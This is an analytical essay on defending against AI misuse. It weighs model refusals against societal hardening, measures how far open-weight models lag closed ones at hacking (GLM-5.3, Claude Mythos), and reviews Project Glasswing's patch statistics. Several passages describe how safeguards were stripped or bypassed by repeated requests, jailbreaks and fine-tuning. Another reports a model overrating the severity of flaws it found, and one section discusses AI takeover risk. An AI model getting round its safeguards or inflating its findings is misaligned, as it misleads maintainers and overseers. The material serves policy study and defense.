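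How well refusals and hardening work together depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attacks are crude and half are subtle. Refusals miss 1 percent of the crude attacks and 19 percent of the subtle ones, an average of 10 percent. Hardening misses 10 percent of the crude attacks and 90 percent of the subtle ones, an average of 50 percent. Multiplying the averages gives 5 successful attacks in 100, but the actual number is 8.6. If hardening instead missed 90 percent of the crude attacks and 10 percent of the subtle ones, its average would be the same, but only 1.4 attacks in 100 would succeed.

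Such an overlap can arise in spear phishing, where the friendly message about a conference gets past the employee for the same reason it gets past the model. More training in spotting suspicious messages would therefore add less protection than its average success rate suggests. The rule requiring a colleague's approval doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the message, so it is more likely to stop the attacks that refusals miss.

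The overlap could grow as defenders adopt AI. If one family of models writes, reviews and tests a program, a flaw the models fail to recognize may pass all three stages. Using a reviewer from another company helps only partly, because different companies train on much of the same public data. Ghanem recommends adding tools that work differently, such as conventional code analyzers and mathematical proofs. Ghanem presents the idea that all three stages fail together as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured whether they do.

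Hardening has a clearer advantage against open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate layered defense with filters, refusal training, identity checks, monitoring, and circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when its internal processing relates to weapons. An attacker can avoid all five by downloading an equally capable model with its safeguards removed, so they offer much less protection than five independent layers would. In its account of layered defense, the *International AI Safety Report* accordingly includes controls outside the model, such as those on laboratory equipment and reagents.

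Layers of defense can also weaken together without anyone noticing. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) cites Reason, whose studies of major accidents found hidden weaknesses behind the immediate error. A utility might postpone replacing old software because AI companies seem to be preventing misuse. This would cause no trouble as long as AI models' refusals worked. Once an equally capable open-weight model appeared, the utility would lose the protection of those refusals while still running the old software.

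### Whether each makes the other more valuable

A simple model helps to test the economists' meaning. Its numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Attackers make N attempts, refusals stop a share r of them, and hardening stops a share s of those that remain. The number of successful attacks is then:

Harm = N(1 − r)(1 − s)

Let N be 100 and r be 0.9, so that ten attempts get past the refusals. Five of these succeed in a poorly hardened society, where s is 0.5, and one succeeds in a well-hardened society, where s is 0.9. Now suppose a developer improves its refusals and r rises to 0.95. The improvement prevents 2.5 successful attacks in the poorly hardened society, where harm falls from 5 to 2.5, but only 0.5 in the well-hardened society, where harm falls from 1 to 0.5.

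So better refusals prevent less harm where hardening is good. The reverse also holds, because r and s play the same part in the formula. The two layers are therefore partial substitutes here. People like layered defense because multiplying small failure rates produces a very low total, but that also leaves less harm for each further improvement to prevent.

However, the formula describes a single moment, so it leaves out the idea that refusals today affect how strong hardening will be by the time attackers get the capability.

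### Adding time

Suppose instead that refusals stop every attempt until the day the capability becomes open, which we can call exposure. After that, attackers make ten attempts a month and refusals stop none of them. Hardening starts at s = 0.5, rises evenly to 0.9 over twelve months, and then stays there. The table compares immediate exposure with exposure delayed by six months, and also shows the results if hardening never improves.

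| Hardening | Delay | Harm in the first 12 months after exposure | Harm in one fixed calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | None | 36 | 36 |
| Rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | Six months | 18 | 12 |
| Stays at 0.5 | None | 60 | 60 |
| Stays at 0.5 | Six months | 60 | 30 |

Without a delay, hardening stops an average of 70 percent of the year's 120 attempts, and 36 succeed. With the delay, attackers begin in month seven. Over their first six months, hardening stops an average of 80 percent of their 60 attempts, and 12 succeed. Over the next six months, it stops an average of 90 percent of another 60, and 6 succeed, for a total of 18 in the attackers' first twelve months. A count for the fixed calendar year includes only the first 12 successes, because the year ends before the second six months begin.

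The two ways of counting lead to opposite conclusions. In the first year after exposure, the delay prevents 18 successful attacks if hardening improves and none if it doesn't, so time and hardening are complements. In the fixed calendar year, the delay prevents 24 successful attacks if hardening improves and 30 if it doesn't, so by that count they are substitutes again. The delay removes six months of attacks, and more of those attacks would have succeeded against weaker defenses.

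Which count is better depends on whether delaying harm prevents it. The count after exposure includes the same number of attempts in every case, so it measures only how well prepared society was when they came. It suits a group with one plan, such as poisoning a city's water supply, that will wait until it has the tool it needs. The calendar count assumes that the attempts missing from the first six months will never happen. This is fairer for scams, since a gang that loses half a year of income does not usually go back and rob the people it missed. Even a delayed attack is better than an immediate one, because the police have longer to find the group and its members may lose interest.

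The count after exposure also limits how much delay is worthwhile. By this count, the first six months of delay reduce harm from 36 to 18, and the next six reduce it to 12. Further delay does not reduce harm because hardening has stopped improving. This fits Toner's preference for a limited delay. Someone who wants to restrict a capability permanently has to rely on the calendar count, by which every further month prevents some harm, and then explain how the restriction can last.

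Real refusals don't stop every attempt at misuse, but in this example that makes little difference. If they stopped 90 percent of attempts during the delay instead of all of them, harm in the calendar year would rise from 12 to 14.4.

### Whether a delay speeds hardening up or slows it down

The result in the table depends heavily on the assumption that hardening improves at the same pace whether or not anyone delays the capability. If early access to the model let defenders work twice as fast, s would reach 0.9 before exposure, and harm in the following twelve months would be 12 instead of 18. If the delay made them complacent and they worked at half speed, harm would be 36, the same as with no delay. It would also be 36 if nobody started hardening until the attacks began.

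There is some reason to expect a faster pace. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leading developer can use its more advanced model to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Something like this happened after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that companies including Mozilla used a private version to find and fix flaws in their own software, and that a few weeks' lead may have been enough.

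However, Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) concludes that Mythos and other new AI models made vulnerabilities faster to find but not correspondingly faster to fix. In the model, s rises only when a fix reaches the machines that need it. Early access speeds that up only if defenders were held back by the difficulty of finding flaws.

Others think restriction slows hardening. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that nonproliferation draws attention away from sturdier defenses. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that it also diverts money and political effort, and notes that the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027. The proposal shows that a government can restrict a model while neglecting defense, but not that the restriction caused the neglect, since the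 administration could have wanted a smaller agency anyway. The Stimson Center also accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

Whether society uses a delay to prepare probably depends largely on whether the delay comes with a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues expect policymakers to be more willing to fund resilience when AI is prominent in public debate. A restriction that quietly succeeds prevents the attacks that would keep AI prominent. Mythos was different because Anthropic announced the danger and the restriction together, and officials and companies reacted within weeks. If a discovery were less public, the whole lead time could be wasted. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a developer might hesitate to report dangerous biological abilities in its next model to a government that had overreacted before. Pilz and colleagues had proposed formal arrangements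 for sharing such information for much the same reason, since outsiders cannot use lead time if they don't know it has begun.

Vaccines, stockpiles and disease surveillance also take far longer to put in place than a software patch. If hardening in the model took five years instead of one to rise from 0.5 to 0.9, a six-month delay would prevent about 5 successful attacks in the first year after exposure, not 18. This suggests that refusals alone cannot gain enough time to build biological defenses. Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that governments should begin building them before a dangerous AI model exists. In Toner's terms, this lengthens the buffer through earlier forecasts instead of later release.

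### Dividing effort between the layers

The finding that two layers are substitutes at any given moment might seem to favor choosing the better one and dropping the other. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), explain why this is usually a mistake. They consider disasters that could kill everyone, such as an engineered pandemic, and divide the defenses into three. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience, in a narrower sense than Kapoor and Narayanan's, keeps humanity alive if it does. The probability of extinction from a given risk is:

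p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any one of them halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing proportional reductions and asking which probability is easiest to halve. In the earlier example, where refusals missed 10 percent of attempts and hardening missed 50 percent, cutting the first figure to 5 percent does as much good as cutting the second to 25 percent. Comparing percentage points would be misleading, because the first cut is 5 points and the second is 25.

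The layer whose chance of failure is cheapest to halve changes as work proceeds. Early improvements to a layer tend to be easier than later ones, so beyond a certain point the next dollar does more good elsewhere. With a large enough budget, it is usually best to spend on all three layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make an exception for a layer that is almost certain to fail. Once a large asteroid has caused a catastrophe, for example, little can stop the damage from becoming global, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead.

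Refusals could end up in a similar position. When anyone can download an equally capable model, refusals will almost certainly fail to stop an attacker who is willing to switch to it, and making them stricter will help little against that person. How many attackers would switch is a separate question. Prevention would still be possible either way, because it also includes hardening measures such as screening DNA orders.

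This advice is hard to apply to AI misuse because there is no single budget to divide. AI companies pay for refusals, while governments, utilities, hospitals and software makers pay for most hardening. If Anthropic dropped a filter, the money it saved would not go toward a hospital's generator. Each organization can consider what its own next dollar would achieve, but none can shift money between layers as the formula describes.

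Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave out interactions between the layers, though they mention that travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment, so that a stronger response weakens resilience. For refusals and hardening, the most important interaction concerns timing. Raising s by 0.05 prevents only half a successful attack per 100 attempts while refusals stop 90 of them, but prevents five once refusals stop none. Hardening therefore looks least worthwhile during the lead time, which is when work on the slower measures has to start.

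## How long open-weight models take to catch up, and what can lengthen it

Most measurements of the lead time concern hacking, because a test can check automatically whether an attack worked. The usual method is to give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases. For the leading open-weight models of mid-2026, the estimates range from four to seven months.

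### Measuring the gap in hacking ability

The most detailed account is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It used two kinds of test. One consisted of 70 narrow tasks that each test a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI rates 18 of the tasks as within reach of a technical person with little security experience, and 8 as work for someone with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

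GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model five months older.

The other test used simulated computer networks, in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 progressed like Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A stall also doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

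In similar AISI tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, so the gap has since narrowed. The newer open-weight models were also cheaper to run than the Claude models. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

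The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the same model differently. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines scores from several benchmarks using a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. This puts models on one scale even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

Lyptus Research measured the length of tasks that models can complete, expressed as the time a human would need. The Decoder reports that the study covered 291 tasks and found that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models were also about 5.7 months behind the best closed models, which suggests that they could handle tasks about half as long.

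The research group Epoch AI keeps a cyber index of about fifteen benchmarks, which it says mostly measure how well a model can construct exploits. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the index to place GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Two other sources measure general ability rather than hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates since 2025, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between each major open-weight release and the first publicly available closed model with the same score.

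| Source | Open-weight model | Type of test | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks in all subjects | 6 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Several | Length of hacking task | 5.7 months |
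| Barry | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best from January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | General ability | 64 days |
| Raschka | Ergo (Amazon, US) | General ability | 175 days |

### Why the estimates differ

A model can catch up at one task and stay behind at another. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it. By Z.AI's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Claude Mythos 5, the restricted Anthropic model released in June, at finding flaws but not at building exploits. On a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

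The lag in general ability is an unreliable stand-in for the lag in hacking, though general scores are easier to find. In the table, CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in hacking, whereas Epoch AI's two figures show a longer lag in hacking. These results cover different models and months, but they leave even the direction of the difference uncertain.

The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on graduate-level science questions, and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April 2026, scored 92.9 percent. Both scores are near the top of the scale, so the test barely distinguishes the two models. On a programming test that CAISI has kept private so that no developer could have trained on the answers, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1 percent. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7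 and 4.8 at coding, but on the private test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

The effort put into testing also affects the result. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3-Codex's token budget from two million to ten million, the length of task the model could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. An evaluator who gives every model a small token budget may miss differences that would matter to an attacker with a larger one. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

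The measured lag also depends on its starting point. Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, and notes that developers may have had private models with the same scores earlier. His method therefore leaves out any period when only chosen partners could use a model, though that period may be the most useful part of the lead time for defenders among those partners.

These tests leave out much that would affect a real attack. AISI's simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer filters to measure their full capabilities. That is the right comparison for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up, but ordinary customers get the closed models with the filters on. Someone those filters would have stopped may first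 get real access to the capability when the open-weight model is released.

None of the estimates gives a lead time for biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, in more detail, than the US models did. But the test did not measure whether the answers were correct. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results.

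### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Measuring the lag in months also leaves out how much a capability can change in that time. The best-documented case began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, a program for defensive work.

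Anthropic was cautious because Mythos Preview was far better at exploiting software flaws than its previous model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them without help. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The most serious result is making the browser run any program the attacker chooses. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview achieved this for 21 of the 41 flaws. One other model achieved it for two, with the help of additional software from its developer, and the rest achieved it for none.

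A newer version of Mythos Preview followed within weeks. It completed AISI's 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Open-weight models were still far from this level in June, when GLM-5.2 arrived and stalled well short of the end of the attack. On ExploitBench, which awards partial credit, CAISI measured 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. AISI cautioned in July that the four-month lag it had just measured could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

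GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.AI announced the model on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks because of these abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.AI reported a score of 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, close to what CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although the two organizations may have run the test differently. Z.AI then published the weights under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, a little under five months after Mythos Preview's abilities became public knowledge.

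In Anthropic's own comparison that followed, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts (about 12 percent) and Mythos Preview produced 56 (about 14 percent). *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that malicious users now had access to models of similar ability. It also notes that defenders had used the interval to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The attacks could also be cheap. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version, assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40.

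Anthropic competes with Z.AI and had reason to present its rival's release as reckless, but other evaluators also found a large advance. CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier and rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). The model did less well on longer tests set by the security firm Irregular. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model but still behind the leading closed ones.

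These findings help to reconcile Anthropic's comparison with Barry's estimate of six to seven months. GLM-5.3 came nearest to Mythos Preview at building individual exploits from known flaws. Its average across many tests was lower, and closed models had improved again since April. Which figure matters depends on the attacker. Toner's distinction between the frontier and a fixed capability implies that a criminal who needs one browser exploit gains little from later advances at the frontier. GLM-5.3 might still be inadequate for a long intrusion.

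GLM-5.3's safeguards proved weak. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI had noticed a related weakness in GLM-5.2, which refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state one. By the end of September, people were already sharing versions of GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed.

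### What shortens the lead time

Training gets cheaper over time, so more developers can reach a given level of capability each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Improving an existing model can cost even less, as with GLM-5.3. According to VentureBeat's *GLM-5.3 is here with advanced cyber capabilities*, Z.AI reused the base model of GLM-5.2 instead of training a new one. Training a base model is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Z.AI improved the existing base through post-training, the later stage that shapes what a model does with its knowledge. As part of post-training, the model practiced finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments.

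Exploit-building ability more than doubled in about two months without a new base model, which makes it hard to predict lead times from the cost of computing. Tests of GLM-5.2 in June and July were a poor guide to what the same base could support in August. Its weights were public by then, so another group with enough skill and computing power could have tried similar training. A developer who publishes a model therefore gives others a starting point for building stronger ones, and some of them may not delay release.

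This kind of practice works well for hacking because a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit succeeded. It is harder to arrange for biology, where an experiment needs a laboratory and may take days or weeks. Lead times might therefore be longer in biology, but this would need to be measured before anyone relies on it.

Developers can also use distillation, in which they collect a stronger model's answers to many questions and train their own model to produce similar ones. This saves some of the work of discovering good answers independently. Access controls can slow distillation, because developers cannot collect answers from a model they cannot use. Rivals had little opportunity to distill Mythos Preview while only selected partners had access. GLM-5.3 still nearly matched it within five months, so the restriction at most slowed rivals' progress.

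Theft would shorten the lead time most abruptly. Someone who copied a closed model's weights would have its full capability the same day, without the developer's external filters, and could publish the weights for others to use. The early leak of Llama shows that weights can get out even when a developer means to share them only with researchers. Lead times measured from past releases do not account for theft or leaks.

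Hardware requirements can lengthen the delay, at least for a while. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 320 gigabytes, far more than a gaming computer's memory. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. An attacker who runs everything at home may therefore have to wait several months longer than one willing to rent a server.

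### Delaying the release of weights

The simplest way to lengthen the lead time is to release the weights later. Z.AI's two-week delay lengthened the time between Mythos Preview's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights by about a tenth. KrASIA reports that the company also reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for partners and verified users under a trusted access program. Once the weights were out, the program could restrict only what people did on the company's own service.

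Two weeks is short compared with the time hardening takes, but Z.AI could have chosen a longer period. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their models that are best at building exploits, and have set no date for making the weights public.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered system in which the length of the delay depends on evidence. A developer would widen access to a model only after credible tests show that it can manage the risks, so vetted researchers might get the model long before anyone could download it. But the paper's survey of the field also finds that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes a comparable one. The lead time ends when any company publishes an equally capable model, so a careful company can extend it only until the least careful one catches up.

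### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can instead try to publish a model that never acquired the dangerous ability, by removing the relevant material from the training data. Hacking is a difficult case because filtering the base model's training data does not rule out later practice, which is partly how GLM-5.3 became better at finding vulnerabilities.

Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that understands how a program manages its memory has learned much of what it needs to break the program, even if it has never read a hacking guide. Removing that knowledge would make the model much less useful to programmers.

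The benefit could be greater in biology, where some dangerous tasks depend on specialized knowledge that few other users need. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, guesses that removing troublesome virology data, or making a model unlearn it, might reduce the risk of bioterrorism with an open-weight model by a factor of two or three. A determined group could still train the model on the missing material, but this would take extra work, and the model might not learn it as well as if it had been included from the start. Greenblatt also asks people who build on a filtered model not to restore the missing knowledge in published versions.

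### Safeguards that survive alteration

Fine-tuning can remove ordinary refusals because the model still has the underlying abilities. Researchers want safeguards that resist this, and one approach is to train a model so that restoring a dangerous ability takes much more work or damages its other abilities. If this worked, a developer could publish a model's weights without giving everyone its dangerous abilities.

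Published models still fall well short of this. CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately resistant to public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, but CAISI tested only prompts, not changes to the weights. AISI met little resistance from open-weight models even without changing the weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks but complied after the request was repeated a few times.

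Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose weakened its safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. A lasting safeguard would therefore have to withstand both deliberate attacks and the routine changes people download open-weight models to make.

### Restricting release by law

Governments could require developers to withhold dangerous models, but many of their rules concentrate on closed models or rely on voluntary action. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain frontier models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that it does not appear to cover open-weight models. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate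 them. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models covers both open and closed models, and it emphasizes safeguards before release because developers cannot monitor how open models are used afterward. China's 2023 rules for generative AI also apply to both, although Özcan and colleagues describe them as mostly about content, intellectual property and user rights.

Raschka's figures suggest that one country could achieve little alone. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score first reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. A ban on open-weight releases by the United States alone would not have changed the lead time in general ability, because Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been available. A ban by China alone would have lengthened it by about three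 months. An agreement between the two countries could do more, until developers elsewhere caught up.

License terms are a weaker version of the same idea. A developer can publish weights and forbid military or criminal uses, but someone planning a crime has little reason to comply. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the license prohibited it.

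A Lawfare article calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends preparing for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The record in hacking supports that as a long-term forecast, but it does not show that delaying it by a few months is worthless.

### What a longer delay would cost

Restrictions that hold back open-weight models also hold back their benefits. According to AISI, users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to an unusual task, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Researchers can also examine the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require. Direct estimates of the economic value are scarce. Özcan and colleagues cite a study projecting that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 percent to national economies in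 the long run, but most of that software has nothing to do with AI.

Greenblatt argues for tolerating the open release of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, even though he roughly estimates that this would cause 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if such models existed only behind good safeguards. He wrote soon after Anthropic had said that it could not rule out this ability in Claude Opus 4, a closed model from 2025.

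Almost all of that average comes from a small chance of a disaster. Greenblatt puts the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks that open-weight models would raise the chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his higher average implies a larger increase or some chance of much deadlier outbreaks. He stresses that his estimate is very uncertain and depends on how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large.

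Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that the releases would probably do more good than harm, because he worries more about AI systems later taking control from humans. He puts the chance that this eventually happens at roughly 30 percent, and he expects perhaps 20 percent of humanity to die from this and other AI-related causes. Open-weight models might reduce that risk by letting researchers outside AI companies study and alter capable systems, and by making more people aware of what AI can do.

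Such different harms can be comparable because the larger risk has such a high expected death toll. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Reducing that total by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives on average, as many people as Greenblatt estimates would die from a year of open release. If the expected toll were 0.1 percent of humanity, or eight million people, saving as many lives would require a reduction of one part in 80. The conclusion depends heavily on a forecast that many people would dispute, and on whether open weights reduce the larger risk at all. Greenblatt concedes that they might increase it in some ways, for example by helping outside researchers make AI more capable.

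The claimed research benefit is also uncertain. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models, which become dangerously capable later, and withhold the largest without hindering research much. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to move to larger models over time.

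He argues that people worried mainly about losing control of AI should not use their political influence to oppose these releases, but he does not campaign for the releases himself, describing them as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He would probably consider open release harmful once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by 1.5 times, or could survive and spread without human help, and he expects the biological danger to grow sharply once they can help develop new weapons. Companies could weaken the case for open release before then by giving outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

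## Using the time to secure software

Software makers had a little under five months between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the day Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3. The benefit of that time depends on how many flaws they found and fixed on users' machines. Finding flaws takes much less effort with AI, but most of the later steps still depend on people.

### From discovery to installation

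One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use for encryption. According to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), an attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates that a browser uses to recognize a bank's real website.

A flaw that a model reports is only a candidate at first. Someone has to reproduce it, confirm it is real and judge its severity, and Anthropic engaged six outside security firms to do this. A private report then goes to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. They write a fix, test it and release a new version. With a library such as wolfSSL, every device maker must then build the new version into its own software, and device owners must install the update. If any of these people fails to act, devices remain vulnerable.

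People who find a software flaw conventionally keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. This gives maintainers time to fix the flaw and users time to update, but outsiders cannot check a company's claims about what it has found until the details are published.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* gives an idea of how cheap it has become to find software flaws and draft patches for them. In one run, the company's automated system confirmed 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted a patch for each. Someone with limited access to a machine could use such a flaw to take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. People still have to review the patches before they go into Linux.

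By contrast, Anthropic reported in May that flaws found by Mythos Preview and rated high or critical took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports.

### What Glasswing's numbers count

In the first month of Project Glasswing, about 50 partner organizations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them serious. Anthropic gave no total for how many flaws the partners had fixed. Mozilla's result is more informative because the company found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

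Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself and publishes a running count of reports and patches. Coopersmith (2026) shared the early figures with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
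| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6 percent of the reported flaws by May and 12 percent by November. But reports arrived much faster than patches, so the number of reports without a patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Part of that backlog is not dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he had examined 34 of them by early November. Nineteen did not describe vulnerabilities, six described minor ones, and the other nine were still undecided.

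Anthropic also reports on its dashboard that 94.2 percent of findings are real. That rate covers only the 6,376 candidates that the outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. It includes bugs that someone else had already reported or that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Real flaws are also not always serious. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent as serious.

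Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, considers the program a failure based on its public ledger, where Anthropic lists individual findings. In November the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since early September, while Anthropic had added almost 12,000 candidates.

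The stall largely disappears in the dashboard's figures. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The count was 421 in September, so maintainers had fixed about 208 more flaws in two months. That is slow given the thousands of reports, but many times faster than the ledger suggests.

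Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the 1,654 ledger entries marked as duplicates are evidence of poor sorting. VulnCheck's Garrity also misreads these entries as evidence that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic delays its reports. Garrity's worry has some basis, though, since maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

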